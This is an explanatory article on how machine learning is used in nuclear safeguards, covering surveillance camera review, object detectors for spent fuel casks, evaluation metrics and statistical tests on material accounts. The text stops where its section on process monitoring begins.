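# Machine learning in nuclear safeguards, material accounting and arms-control verification

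## What nuclear safeguards check and where machine learning is used

Nuclear safeguards are the measures an inspectorate takes to verify that a state uses its nuclear material and facilities only as declared and for peaceful purposes. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel could enrich it further for a weapon, so nearly every country with a civilian nuclear programme has agreed to let outsiders check on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body founded in 1957 under the auspices of the United Nations, does most of the checking. The European Commission runs a parallel inspectorate in the European Union under the Euratom Treaty.

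Inspectors measure material, put seals on containers, install cameras and take samples. Analysts at headquarters compare the results with what the state has reported, and with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. Machine learning, meaning software that extracts patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, is used mostly to pick out the camera images or publications most likely to deserve a person's time. People still draw the safeguards conclusion, the IAEA's formal annual judgement on a state.

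### The legal basis

Most safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards. They usually do so through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country. The state keeps accounts of that material and sends them to the IAEA with information on its facilities. These reports are the state declaration, which IAEA inspectors have the right to verify on site.

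Some states are exceptions to this pattern. The five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) have voluntarily offered parts of their civilian nuclear industry for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and their agreements cover only particular facilities or material. Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual procedures. The original version suspended so much that the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about the 13 states that still had it in mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). At that date, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in force. Madden, an IAEA evaluator, put the number at 192 in 2026 in *IAEA's non-proliferation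 safeguards and industry's role*.

Under comprehensive agreements, inspectors routinely checked reported material and had few means of noticing unreported activities, such as those revealed in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s. The IAEA's Board of Governors responded in 1997 with a model text called the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it also reports on uranium mines, nuclear research, relevant imports and exports, and future plans. The state must also admit inspectors to places they would otherwise have no right to enter, which is known as complementary access. The protocol is voluntary, and in June 2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with one in force and 47 without. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union called such protocols "indispensable" if the agency is to give credible assurance that nothing has gone unreported.

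Under the 1957 Euratom treaty, the European Commission must satisfy itself that users do not divert nuclear material from the purposes they declared. These rules are European law and bind companies directly, so a fuel plant in Germany or France reports to the Commission, which has its own inspectors and can impose sanctions. The rules cover civilian material in France even though France is a nuclear-weapon state. Under a separate agreement, the Commission passes the accounts of the member states without nuclear weapons to the IAEA, which verifies them for itself. The two inspectorates share equipment and, increasingly, software. The IAEA reported that a data-review package it had developed with the Commission went into use at more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025.

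### Declared material and undeclared activity

Safeguards involve two different jobs. The inspectorate confirms that a state has not diverted the material it declared, working from a list that gives, for example, the number of fuel assemblies in a pond or uranium cylinders in a store. It also looks, without such a list, for undeclared activity, meaning nuclear work or material that the state was obliged to report and did not.

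Machine learning is well suited to monitoring declared facilities, which produce steady streams of similar data from known places. It is harder to apply to the search for undeclared activity, because that search covers a whole country and its trade, and there are very few confirmed past cases to learn from.

The wording of the annual conclusions also shows this. Of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force during 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Specialists call this the broader conclusion because "all" includes any undeclared material. For 61 others, the IAEA could draw that conclusion only for declared material. According to the European Union, 75 states held the broader conclusion in 2025 and 63 were still under evaluation.

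A group of IAEA staff evaluates each state using everything the agency knows about it. The group identifies the paths the state could take to obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. The IAEA sorts these paths into near term (two years or less), medium term and long term (five years or more). Shorter paths and those involving the most sensitive material get more inspection. By mid-2025, the IAEA had applied a standardised version of this procedure to 45 of the states that held the broader conclusion. The standardised version added few field visits, and the expected number stayed the same or fell for almost all states.

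None of these methods works without access. Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States attacked three. A year later, the IAEA (2026) could not conclude that Iran's declared material was still in peaceful use because it lacked declarations and access, which better software could not have replaced.

### Three sources of information

The evaluators draw on the state's declarations, on the inspectorate's own measurements and monitoring, and on information from elsewhere.

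Declarations include accounting reports, descriptions of how each facility is built and used, and any further information required under an Additional Protocol. Most now arrive electronically, and by June 2025, 127 states had joined the IAEA's secure web portal. Some still arrive on paper, and the agency has begun using document-processing software to reduce manual data entry.

Inspectors gather their own evidence, starting with measurements. Instruments can identify and often quantify material from the radiation it gives off, without opening the container. Laboratories analyse small samples more exactly. Cloth swipes can pick up microscopic particles that point to unreported work. According to NTI's tutorial on safeguards, inspectors also compare a building with the design the state submitted, to confirm that no one has misused the facility. At plants that handle nuclear material as powder,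 liquid or gas, the IAEA compares the amount that should be there with the amount it measures. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF), which is rarely exactly zero.

Inspectors cannot stay at every site, so between visits they rely on containment and surveillance, meaning seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved material since the last check. The aim is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that verified material has not been moved or changed. This continuity is easily lost, as when North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009. According to Georgia Tech's explainer on inspection tools, the remaining evidence there comes from satellite images, airborne traces and seismic data, all gathered from outside the country.

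The remaining information comes from outside the inspection system, including commercial satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and news. These sources matter most for detecting undeclared activity, because they are the only ones that neither the state's reports nor an inspector's itinerary limits. The IAEA already uses machine learning on such material to check whether declarations are complete, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

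### Workload and budget

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples. These figures come from a video shown at the agency's November 2026 symposium, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

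Most of these figures are flat or slightly down from 2023, when the IAEA spent 14,302 days on 3,136 field verifications, maintained 1,376 cameras and verified 26,000 seals. But the number of satellite images it acquired rose by more than half in two years, from 1,768 in 2023. Inspections have not surged, so any pressure for automation comes from the volume of data that each camera and satellite delivers, and from the growth that the agency expects as countries build more reactors, including small and floating designs that inspectors have little experience with.

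Funding is not keeping pace. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, 39% of its €436.1 million operational regular budget. Member states agreed to zero nominal growth, which holds the total at its 2025 level in euros regardless of inflation. The secretariat had asked for an inflation adjustment, and removing it cut the proposal by 3.8% a year. Staff are scarce as well. Eleven new inspectors completed the six-month introductory course in the year to June 2025.

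The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget but relies heavily on voluntary contributions from member states and other partners for new tools. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the tools that need these contributions, and cites a growing workload and strained budgets among the reasons for the agency's current strategy. The strategy includes SGAi, an initiative to find uses for AI in safeguards and write the rules for them.

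### The machine learning involved

An inspectorate could use machine learning to spot spent fuel containers in camera images. The algorithm starts from many images that people have already labelled "container" or "no container", and adjusts the numbers inside a model step by step until the model's answers agree with the labels as often as possible. Developers then test whether the model also gets new images right. A programmer who tried to write down what a container looks like would soon run into trouble with bad lighting, odd angles and half-hidden objects.

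A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as an image, a document or a radiation reading, to a category. Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alert. A lower threshold catches more real events but also causes more false alarms.

Labelled examples are scarce in safeguards because facilities differ, footage is confidential, and someone who knows the plant has to do the labelling. One remedy is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks with few new examples. Foundation models include the large language models behind chatbots and models that handle images and text together. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the summary of a workshop with 30 outside experts, concluded that such models can give useful results with very little labelled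 data. The participants also proposed experiments with synthetic data, simulated or generated examples that stand in for scarce or confidential ones, provided that someone checks whether any gain holds up in real conditions. For finding and classifying text, they suggested considering smaller, more traditional models, whose workings are easier to inspect.

Training examples are scarcest for the events that matter most. An inspectorate can collect thousands of images of ordinary container movements, but it has far fewer examples of diversions, and for practical purposes may have none. This is the reason for distinguishing between recognising known events, which requires examples of those events, and detecting anomalies, which requires only examples of normal operation. An anomaly detection model learns what a storage hall or a set of plant measurements usually looks like and flags departures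 from it, so in principle it can catch something nobody thought of in advance. However, unusual events are not necessarily suspicious. The model may also flag a new lamp, a repair crew or a recalibrated sensor, and a person has to look into each one.

### Recall, precision and false alarm rate

Nearly every test of such systems uses three measures. In an invented example, 10 of 1,010 camera images show somebody moving a container and the other 1,000 show nothing of interest. The software flags 59 images, of which 9 show a real movement and 50 are false alarms.

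Recall is the share of real events that the system finds, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real, here 9 out of 59, or about 15%.

The same system can look excellent or poor depending on which figure its makers quote. Precision is low because only about one in a hundred images shows a movement (the base rate), so even a low false-alert rate on the many harmless images produces a lot of false alerts. If movements were rarer, the same software would have even lower precision. Overall accuracy, which often appears in headlines, is close to useless here because software that never raised an alert would be right about 99% of the images and miss every movement.

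Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on the task. An inspector reviewing footage now looks at 59 images instead of 1,010, which is worthwhile only if missing one movement in ten is acceptable. Low precision does far more harm when each alert identifies a company or a country.

### What is in use

In the table, "deployed" means that inspectorate staff use the tool in their work, "tested" means that researchers have tried it on real or simulated data but it is not in routine use, and "proposed" means that it is still an idea or a stated need. The entries for the inspectorate's own tools are based on the IAEA's report to mid-2025, its workshop summary, its January 2026 priorities and, for satellite images, Parada and colleagues.

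| Application | What goes in | What comes out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera review | Surveillance images from facilities | Images that an inspector should look at | Deployed: authorised at seven facilities in Canada, validated for one in Japan |
| Open-source screening | Publications, news, web pages | Items that an analyst should read first | Deployed |
| Paper declarations | Hard copies of state reports | Digital records | Deployed |
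| Staff chatbot | Questions from safeguards staff | Text for administrative work | Deployed, offline |
| Satellite image analysis | Commercial images | Sites or changes for an analyst to examine | Deployed in part; wider use of radar and infrared data proposed |
| Material accounts | Plant measurements over time | Warnings of a possible loss | Tested |
| Radiation measurements | Spectra from detectors | Type or amount of material | Tested; highly automated review proposed |
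| Trade monitoring | Trade records | Transactions worth a closer look | Proposed for routine use |
| Equipment maintenance | Data from cameras and other devices | Early warning of a fault | Proposed |
| Arms-control monitoring | Radiation, seismic and image data | Evidence on whether a party keeps to a treaty | Mostly tested, outside IAEA safeguards |

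## Reviewing surveillance camera footage

An inspector may visit a reactor only a few times a year, and cameras monitor it between visits. Someone has to review many images in which nothing relevant happens, which made this work an obvious candidate for machine learning.

### From camera to inspector

Surveillance cameras watch places where nuclear material is stored or moved, such as the hall above a spent fuel pond. Inspectors collect the images on site, or the cameras send them to the inspectorate over a remote link. A reviewer then compares what the images show with what the operator declared. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes Euratom inspectors doing this in a video review room in Luxembourg. The Centre says the work involves thousands of hours of footage from around 100 nuclear power plants and many other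 fuel installations in the EU.

Reviewers may make a general check of surveillance footage, search for a specific event, or follow up an anomaly recorded by another instrument, according to *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* (Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, 2018). In each case, most of the footage shows routine plant operations. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) reports that inspectors at some facilities need several person-days on average to review one month of footage. The work is becoming more urgent because a growing number of facilities require analysis in near real time, according to *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* (Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira, 2022).

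Inspectors told Cui and colleagues that transfers of spent fuel were among the most time-consuming events to review. Fuel that comes out of a reactor is hot and highly radioactive, so operators keep it under water for years. Later they load it into a heavy shielded container called a cask, dry it, and move it to a storage area on the site or elsewhere. Moving one cask can take one to two weeks, and the reviewer has to follow it from camera to camera through scenes full of people, cranes and other containers, usually under pressure to finish. The reviewer cannot skim the footage, because spent fuel contains plutonium.

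### Scene-change and motion detection

For more than two decades, inspectorates reviewed footage with a program called the General Advanced Review Software (GARS). It could find black images and gaps in the record, but it helped reviewers mainly through scene-change detection. The reviewer marked an area of interest in the picture, such as the surface of the pond, and the software flagged successive images that differed within that area by more than a set amount.

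This leaves less footage to review, but the software only measures change, so it also flags a technician walking past or a crane carrying something unrelated. The reviewer has to dismiss each of these alerts by eye. Monitoring a small, well-placed area reduces irrelevant alerts, but placing it well takes detailed knowledge of the plant. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* (2015) notes that the method can work for regular processes if the reviewer has that knowledge.

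The same paper describes an alternative from the Joint Research Centre called VideoZoom, which detects changes across the whole picture and summarises them in four layers of increasing detail. The reviewer zooms in on whatever looks relevant. A group of IAEA inspectors tried it on a set of benchmark reviews with promising results, and the agency started a project to develop it for its newer cameras. VideoZoom made irrelevant changes quicker to dismiss, but the reviewer still had to identify them.

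GARS was becoming hard to maintain. It had been designed for an older camera model and met reviewers' needs less and less well. Its replacement is Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR), which the IAEA and Euratom tested together. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) explain in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* that it plays several synchronised streams side by side, from both old and new cameras, so a reviewer can arrange the views in the order a cask would pass through them. It detects motion better than GARS, lets reviewers save unfinished reviews, and produces a more informative report. Inspectors in the acceptance tests expected it to shorten reviews significantly. Its developers also designed it so that machine learning could be added, and the IAEA's later cask system runs through it.

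### Object detectors for spent fuel casks

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes around particular kinds of objects, each with a label such as "cask" and a confidence score. It does not flag other changes in the image.

The detectors in safeguards research are mostly convolutional neural networks. A convolution slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image and gives a high value wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. Engineers used to design filters by hand, but a convolutional network learns them in training. Its early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and later ones to combinations that make up an object. Older detectors proposed thousands of candidate boxes in each image and examined them all. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of models predicts the position, size and label of every object in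 a single pass. Cui and colleagues chose YOLO partly for its speed, because they wanted a detector that could run on an inspector's laptop.

Training such a network from scratch can take thousands or tens of thousands of labelled images, which safeguards researchers do not have. Cui and colleagues instead used transfer learning, starting with a network that others had trained on public photographs of everyday things like dogs and cars. Its early layers already responded to edges and surfaces, which casks also have, so the team needed far fewer pictures to adapt the later layers to its own objects.

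The IAEA considered it a problem to hand over confidential data and to train models on outside premises, so two American laboratories set up substitute scenes instead of using footage from inspected plants. Brookhaven used a building where it repackages radioactive waste. Sandia used cranes to move white drums, in place of casks, in and out of a deep concrete vault, which it planned to fill with water later. The team took and labelled about 650 images of the objects. The model reached a mean average precision of about 80% on containers in the Brookhaven building.

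Mean average precision is the standard score for object detectors, and it combines precision (the share of alerts that are real) with recall (the share of real objects found). Suppose a set of test images contains four casks, and the detector draws five boxes. Rank the boxes by confidence, and say that the first, second and fourth are right while the third and fifth are wrong. Going down the list, each correct box raises recall by a quarter. Precision is 100% at the first correct box and again at the second. At the fourth box it is 75%, because three of the four boxes so far are right. The average precision is the sum of these values, each weighted by the quarter of recall it adds:

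0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69

The detector never found the fourth cask, so that quarter adds nothing to the score. With several kinds of object, the tester calculates a score for each kind and takes the mean. A box normally counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with one a person drew. The score therefore depends on the labelling as well as the model, and Cui and colleagues found that more precisely drawn boundaries gave higher scores.

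By 2021 the IAEA was working with both laboratories on images from real facilities. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues collected 2,384 surveillance images from 23 cameras in five nuclear facilities and marked the spent fuel casks in them by hand. They trained a YOLO model on roughly 1,900 of these images and tested it on 475 others, picked at random. It reached a mean average precision of 92.9%, and models trained on fewer images did nearly as well.

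The result is now five years old and was good for so small a training set, but it is a limited guide to performance in inspections. If the test images came at random from the same collection as the training images, the training images already showed the same halls through the same cameras, and the model's score at a sixth facility could be much lower. The measure also counts boxes in single images, while an inspector cares about events. A cask on the move for a week appears in many images, so a detector can miss it in several and still catch the transfer. Average precision covers the whole range of confidence thresholds, so it does not give the number of casks the detector would miss at the threshold an inspectorate chose.

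A box around a cask also doesn't show what is happening to the cask. The next experiment used a recurrent network, which carries information from one image to the next and so can recognise a sequence. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network could indicate when casks entered or left a pool in short clips. The IAEA and its partners also began exploring anomaly detection, using a network that learns without labels and flags unexpected behaviour. They called the early results promising.

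### Cask movements at CANDU reactors

The IAEA chose CANDU reactors for its first working system. These Canadian-designed reactors run on natural uranium and are refuelled while operating, so they produce a steady flow of spent fuel in small bundles. As the storage ponds fill, operators move older fuel to dry storage in a long series of cask transfers. Reviewing footage of these transfers places a particularly heavy burden on inspectors, according to *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024). The reviews are also repetitive, which suits a trained model.

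Cameras at the plant transmit their images remotely. Before the inspector begins the review, trained networks on dedicated servers search the images for casks being moved from the pond to the dry storage area. NGSR then marks the events they found with flags on the footage, and can create a report template that already lists predefined activities. The inspector opens each event, decides what it shows and finishes the report.

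According to the 2021 proposal for this arrangement, running such models inside the review software could leave an inspector waiting a long time for results. If the servers process footage as it reaches headquarters, the results are ready when the review begins. However, this design needs a remote connection, which the agency does not have at every site. The IAEA's funding priorities for 2026 include expanded remote monitoring and new capabilities for its future cameras.

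Thomas, Pollack and colleagues describe the system's accuracy in tests as "far superior" to that of the usual motion detection. Motion detection is easy to beat because it cannot tell a cask from a forklift. Still, the result shows that an inspector who used to work through motion alerts has fewer irrelevant ones to dismiss. A harder test for the inspectorate would be to compare the system with a careful person who reviews all the footage.

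The IAEA evidently found the results good enough to use, since it has authorised machine-learning camera review at seven Canadian facilities. In December 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that AI already analyses surveillance footage for the agency, but that "AI still needs a human to make sure it is right", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. Human review (the rule that a person checks a model's output before it counts as a finding) deals well with false alarms, because the person sees them, but does little about missed events unless the person also looks at footage that the software did not flag. A prefilled report saves typing, but it is easier to confirm the entries on a list than to notice that one is missing.

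### Why models transfer poorly between facilities

A model that recognises casks at a Canadian reactor may do badly at a French fuel plant. The basic reason, according to Cui and colleagues, is that nuclear facilities have complex layouts that vary from one to the next, so even similar objects appear against very different backgrounds. The objects also differ in size, colour and shape. A network identifies a cask only by visual patterns that accompanied the label "cask" in its training images, and some of those patterns may come from the floor, the lighting or the camera angle. In a new hall, these patterns are absent or misleading.

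The task also changes, since the relevant event may be a cask leaving a pond at one site and a uranium cylinder arriving in a store at another. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, a 2023 paper by Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, concludes that developers would have to train or adapt a model for each task. It adds that labelling large sets of images for every task would take too much work, and that the inspectorates cannot pay an outside company to do it because the footage is too sensitive.

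Surveillance footage shows the inside of working plants, and operators worry that it could reveal proprietary information. Inspectorates can hold it only under strict rules, which also affect trust between states. Some images leave the site, such as those sent from CANDU plants to the IAEA's servers, but they stay inside systems that the inspectorate controls. Developers of image models therefore cannot publish the footage as a dataset or send it to a labelling firm, and they may not be able to use commercial cloud computing. Either they work inside the secure environment or the inspectors train the models themselves.

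Some researchers have tried to address the shortage with synthetic data. Wolfart and colleagues combined a pretrained model with computer-generated images and a small number of real ones to detect objects of interest. Their initial experiments showed potential, but only in a laboratory. The Limbo dataset mixes real and computer-generated images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, from Sandia, explains that public images of such objects are rare and that off-the-shelf models need further training to detect them. Synthetic images can show an object from every angle, but they can't show the particular hall where a camera hangs unless somebody also builds a computer model of that hall, which would be subject to the same confidentiality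 rules.

### Next Generation Model Trainer

The Joint Research Centre's Next Generation Model Trainer lets inspectors train a separate small model for each area of interest in each camera's view. The Centre adopted this approach when it stopped trying to build a model that works everywhere. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer et al., 2026), a paper by staff of the Centre, Euratom and the IAEA, describes the design.

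Each model has two parts. The first is a large vision model, already trained on a broad collection of images, that turns a picture into a long list of numbers summarising its content. Pictures of similar scenes get similar lists. The second is a lightweight binary classifier that uses this list to give a yes-or-no result, for example whether a cask is in the marked area. The simplest such classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training only has to find these weights, which takes far fewer examples and much less computing power than training a whole network.

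A classifier for one camera has an easier task because it does not have to work in unfamiliar halls. It only has to distinguish images of one corner of a building with a cask in it from images of the same corner without one. An inspector who knows the plant decides what counts as relevant.

An inspector still has to label examples, and the tool uses two techniques to reduce that work. One is active learning, in which the software selects the images to label. Relevant images are rare, so labelling at random would waste most of the inspector's time. The inspector labels a handful of images, and the software trains a rough classifier on them and runs it on the rest. It then typically selects images with scores near the middle, where the classifier is least certain, because labelling these improves the classifier more than labelling another picture of an empty floor. The inspector labels them,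 the software updates the classifier, and the cycle repeats until the results look right.

Label propagation gives an unlabelled image the label of its close neighbours, which the software finds by comparing the images' lists of numbers. If an inspector marks one image as showing a cask on a trolley, a run of nearly identical images can take the same label without further clicks. The method suits surveillance footage well because one image usually looks much like the next. However, one wrong label can spread to dozens of images, and the software may label a rare event as ordinary traffic if the two look very similar.

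The 2023 paper had already proposed putting reviewing, labelling and training into one workflow, so that the inspector controls what the model learns. But an inspectorate with hundreds of cameras ends up with hundreds of models or more to maintain, and someone has to check each one when the operator rearranges the hall or a technician replaces the camera.

### The 98% reduction and the question of missed events

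The Joint Research Centre reported in May 2026 that the tool can cut the number of events needing focused manual review by 98%. In its example, 700 events in a six-month period came down to 11. Reductions of this size would save a lot of review work if they are typical, but this is one example, and the Centre does not name the facility or say how many cameras were involved. Euratom is rolling the software out in installations across the EU, and inspectors keep control of the outcome of each review.

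The Centre also states that the tool is "still spotting everything that matters". The 98% figure does not support that claim, because it measures how much footage was removed from the inspector's list, not whether any of that footage was relevant. If 12 of the 700 events were relevant and the model kept 11 of them, the reduction would still be 98%, but recall would be 92% and the inspector would miss one relevant event.

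To count missed events, a person has to review all the footage without the tool's help, mark the relevant events, and check whether the tool found each one. The test images must also not have been used in training, which takes some care to ensure when the same inspectors train and test the model. The Centre's account describes a lengthy process of testing and validation with inspectors, which may well have included these checks, but it gives neither the number of missed events nor the number of sites. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues ran a validation campaign at the inspectorates, but their abstract doesn't give these figures or the method of counting either. The public support for the claim therefore consists of the developers' own statements and Euratom's decision to use the tool. Euratom has strong reasons to be careful, so its decision is some evidence for the claim, but outsiders can't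 calculate a miss rate from it.

The claim is hard to prove even in a well-run test because relevant events are few. If a model caught all of 11 relevant events, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 24% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 relevant events with no misses, and one camera may not record that many in years. An inspectorate can pool results from many cameras, but each has its own model, so a good average could hide a poor model.

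Inspectors provide the labels and the list of true events, so both omit anything the inspectors overlook, and Cui and colleagues describe manual review as prone to error. Staged trials avoid this problem. In the Sandia vault, for example, the experimenters know when each drum moved because they moved it. A tool that misses an occasional event could still be better than a tired reviewer working through 700 alerts, but confirming this requires measuring how often each misses events. An inspectorate could keep measuring after deployment by having staff regularly review a random sample of what the software discarded.

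### Searching footage by text prompt

The Model Trainer still needs an inspector to label images for every camera. FatCat, a set of review tools from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, is an attempt to reduce that preparation. It uses multimodal foundation models, which handle pictures and text together, and lets a person search images by typing a description (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026, *FatCat*).

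The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers like the ones in the Model Trainer. Models of this kind usually learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures, and training pulls the list for a picture and the list for its caption close together. The software can then turn a phrase such as "a crane lifting a large container" into a list of numbers and rank all the images by how close their lists are to it, without anyone having to train a classifier first. A person accepts or rejects the results.

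Searching footage with a query suits reviews in which an inspector has a particular question, perhaps because a seal or radiation sensor recorded something unusual on a certain day. It is less suited to routine checks that nothing happened. The search always returns its best matches, even if the footage contains nothing relevant, so the reviewer has to decide how far down the ranked list to look. The reviewer must also think of the right thing to search for. The IAEA's 2025 workshop on AI suggested that the agency also explore multimodal models for detecting unexpected movements, which would require more than a search tool.

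Puyleart and colleagues took the toolkit to a training exercise to capture images representative of safeguards work. The software processed the images overnight, and on the last day the team showed the detected objects to participants, who responded well to the text prompts. Their summary gives no figures for recall, false alarms or hours saved. The presentation could not have provided them, because a fair test would have participants review the same footage with and without the tool and would check their findings against a record of what had happened.

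A shortage of examples may also limit FatCat more than the demonstration suggests. General models learn from published pictures, few of which show fuel casks or uranium cylinders. A prompt for a yellow forklift will probably work in any hall, but a prompt for a particular type of transfer cask might not. To test this, an inspectorate would need labelled footage from the facilities it inspects.

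## Detecting losses in nuclear material accounts

Plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, have no fixed set of objects to count, and cameras cannot establish that all the uranium delivered to a fuel plant left again as fuel. The operator measures what arrives, what leaves and what remains, and the inspectorate checks the figures for signs of a loss.

### The material balance

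Operators divide a plant into areas and close the accounts of each one at regular intervals, much as a shop does its stocktaking. The material unaccounted for over a period is:

MUF = beginning inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The last is the amount the operator finds. American documents often call the result the inventory difference, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*.

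In an area that holds only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem such as an accounting mistake. The Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* says to expect a non-zero MUF in a bulk area even when nothing has gone missing.

Measurement error is one reason. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, describe each measured value as the true amount multiplied by an error factor:

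measured amount = true amount × (1 + systematic error + random error)

Random error changes unpredictably from one measurement to the next, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. Systematic error comes from something that stays the same for a while, such as a slightly wrong calibration, and averaging repeated measurements does not reduce it. Both errors grow with the amount measured, so a plant that processes tonnes of material has a larger uncertainty in kilograms than a small plant with equally good instruments.

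Some material also sticks to pipes, filters and ducts. This holdup is missing from the current balance and may show up as an apparent gain in a later one, after a clean-out. People make clerical mistakes too, such as entering a container's weight twice or recording a shipment in the wrong month. MUF can therefore be negative, which suggests a problem with the measurements or the books rather than a loss.

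### Testing a single balance

Take an invented fuel plant that starts a period with 100 kg of low-enriched uranium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and then measures 119.2 kg in stock:

100 + 500 − 480 − 119.2 = 0.8 kg

Whether 0.8 kg matters depends on how precise the measurements are. Suppose each of the four figures has an independent error with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of 0.2 kg. The squares of the standard deviations of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of MUF is the square root of 4 × 0.2², or 0.4 kg. An MUF of 0.8 kg is then 2.0 standard deviations above zero.

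If no material is missing, MUF values follow a bell curve centred on zero. An evaluator who is looking only for losses and accepts a 5% false alarm rate sets the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations. The plant's figure is above this threshold and raises an alarm. Measurement error alone would produce a figure this high about 2.3% of the time. The chance that the alarm has an innocent explanation is a different quantity, because it also depends on how rare real losses are.

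Such an alarm starts an inquiry. The operator and the inspectors can check the records, remeasure some containers and look for holdup. The IAEA's safeguards glossary also describes checks that do not rely solely on the operator's MUF figure. Inspectors measure a random sample of items and compare the results with the operator's values, and they can calculate their own estimate of MUF. The agency also compares the plant's standard deviation with international standards, because a plant with imprecise measurements would otherwise have a high alarm threshold.

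A loss shifts the centre of the bell curve away from zero, and the test has to detect that shift. Shoman and colleagues point out that as measurement uncertainty grows, the probability of detecting a loss falls towards the false alarm rate, where an alarm carries no information. This is why inspectorates pay for laboratory analysis of small samples, which is slow and expensive but much more precise than most instruments on the plant floor. The IAEA even set up a laboratory on site at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan.

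### Sequential tests and near-real-time accounting

An operator who closes the accounts once a year may discover a loss months after it happened. Closing them every month reveals losses sooner and reduces the measurement error in each balance, because less material passes through it, but it also creates more opportunities for false alarms. With twelve balances a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, so an inspectorate that treated every alarm as serious would wrongly accuse almost half of all honest plants each year.

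The calculation of 46% treats the twelve balances as independent, which is not quite true, because each month's ending inventory is the next month's beginning inventory. If the operator measures the stock at the end of June 0.3 kg too low, June's MUF comes out 0.3 kg too high and July's 0.3 kg too low. Statisticians have developed sequential tests that account for this and judge the whole series of balances together.

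The simplest approach is to add up the MUF values. In the cumulative total, the June and July errors cancel, but errors in measuring what enters and leaves still accumulate. A more refined method, standardised independent transformed MUF (SITMUF), uses the earlier balances to calculate what the next MUF should be if nothing is missing. The evaluator subtracts that expected value from the actual one and divides the result by the remaining standard deviation. If there has been no loss, this turns the correlated MUF values into independent ones that vary around zero with a standard deviation of about one.

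Evaluators then usually apply Page's test, published in 1954 for factory quality control. They keep a running total, adding each new SITMUF value minus a small fixed allowance, and reset it to zero whenever it would become negative. Ordinary variation leaves the total near zero, while a persistent shift pushes it up until it crosses an alarm level. Evaluators choose that level to give an acceptable false alarm rate for the whole year, which removes the 46% problem. *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data* (Burr and Hamada, 2014) applies a joint version of such a cumulative-sum test to SITMUF and to the residuals of another time-series method.

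Near-real-time accounting combines these tests with frequent balances that the operator draws up while the plant is running. It has been the main line of safeguards research on bulk plants since the 1980s and is the standard any learned method has to beat. Its weakness is cost, because it needs precise measurements of the nuclear material itself at many points.

### Process monitoring

Operators of every large plant already record a great deal of other data to run the process, including temperatures, pressures, flow rates and tank levels. Inspectorates would like to use these data to detect losses with fewer laboratory samples. A tank gauge may be very accurate, but it measures the height of a liquid and not the plutonium dissolved in it, so someone has to work out how the height relates to the amount of plutonium.

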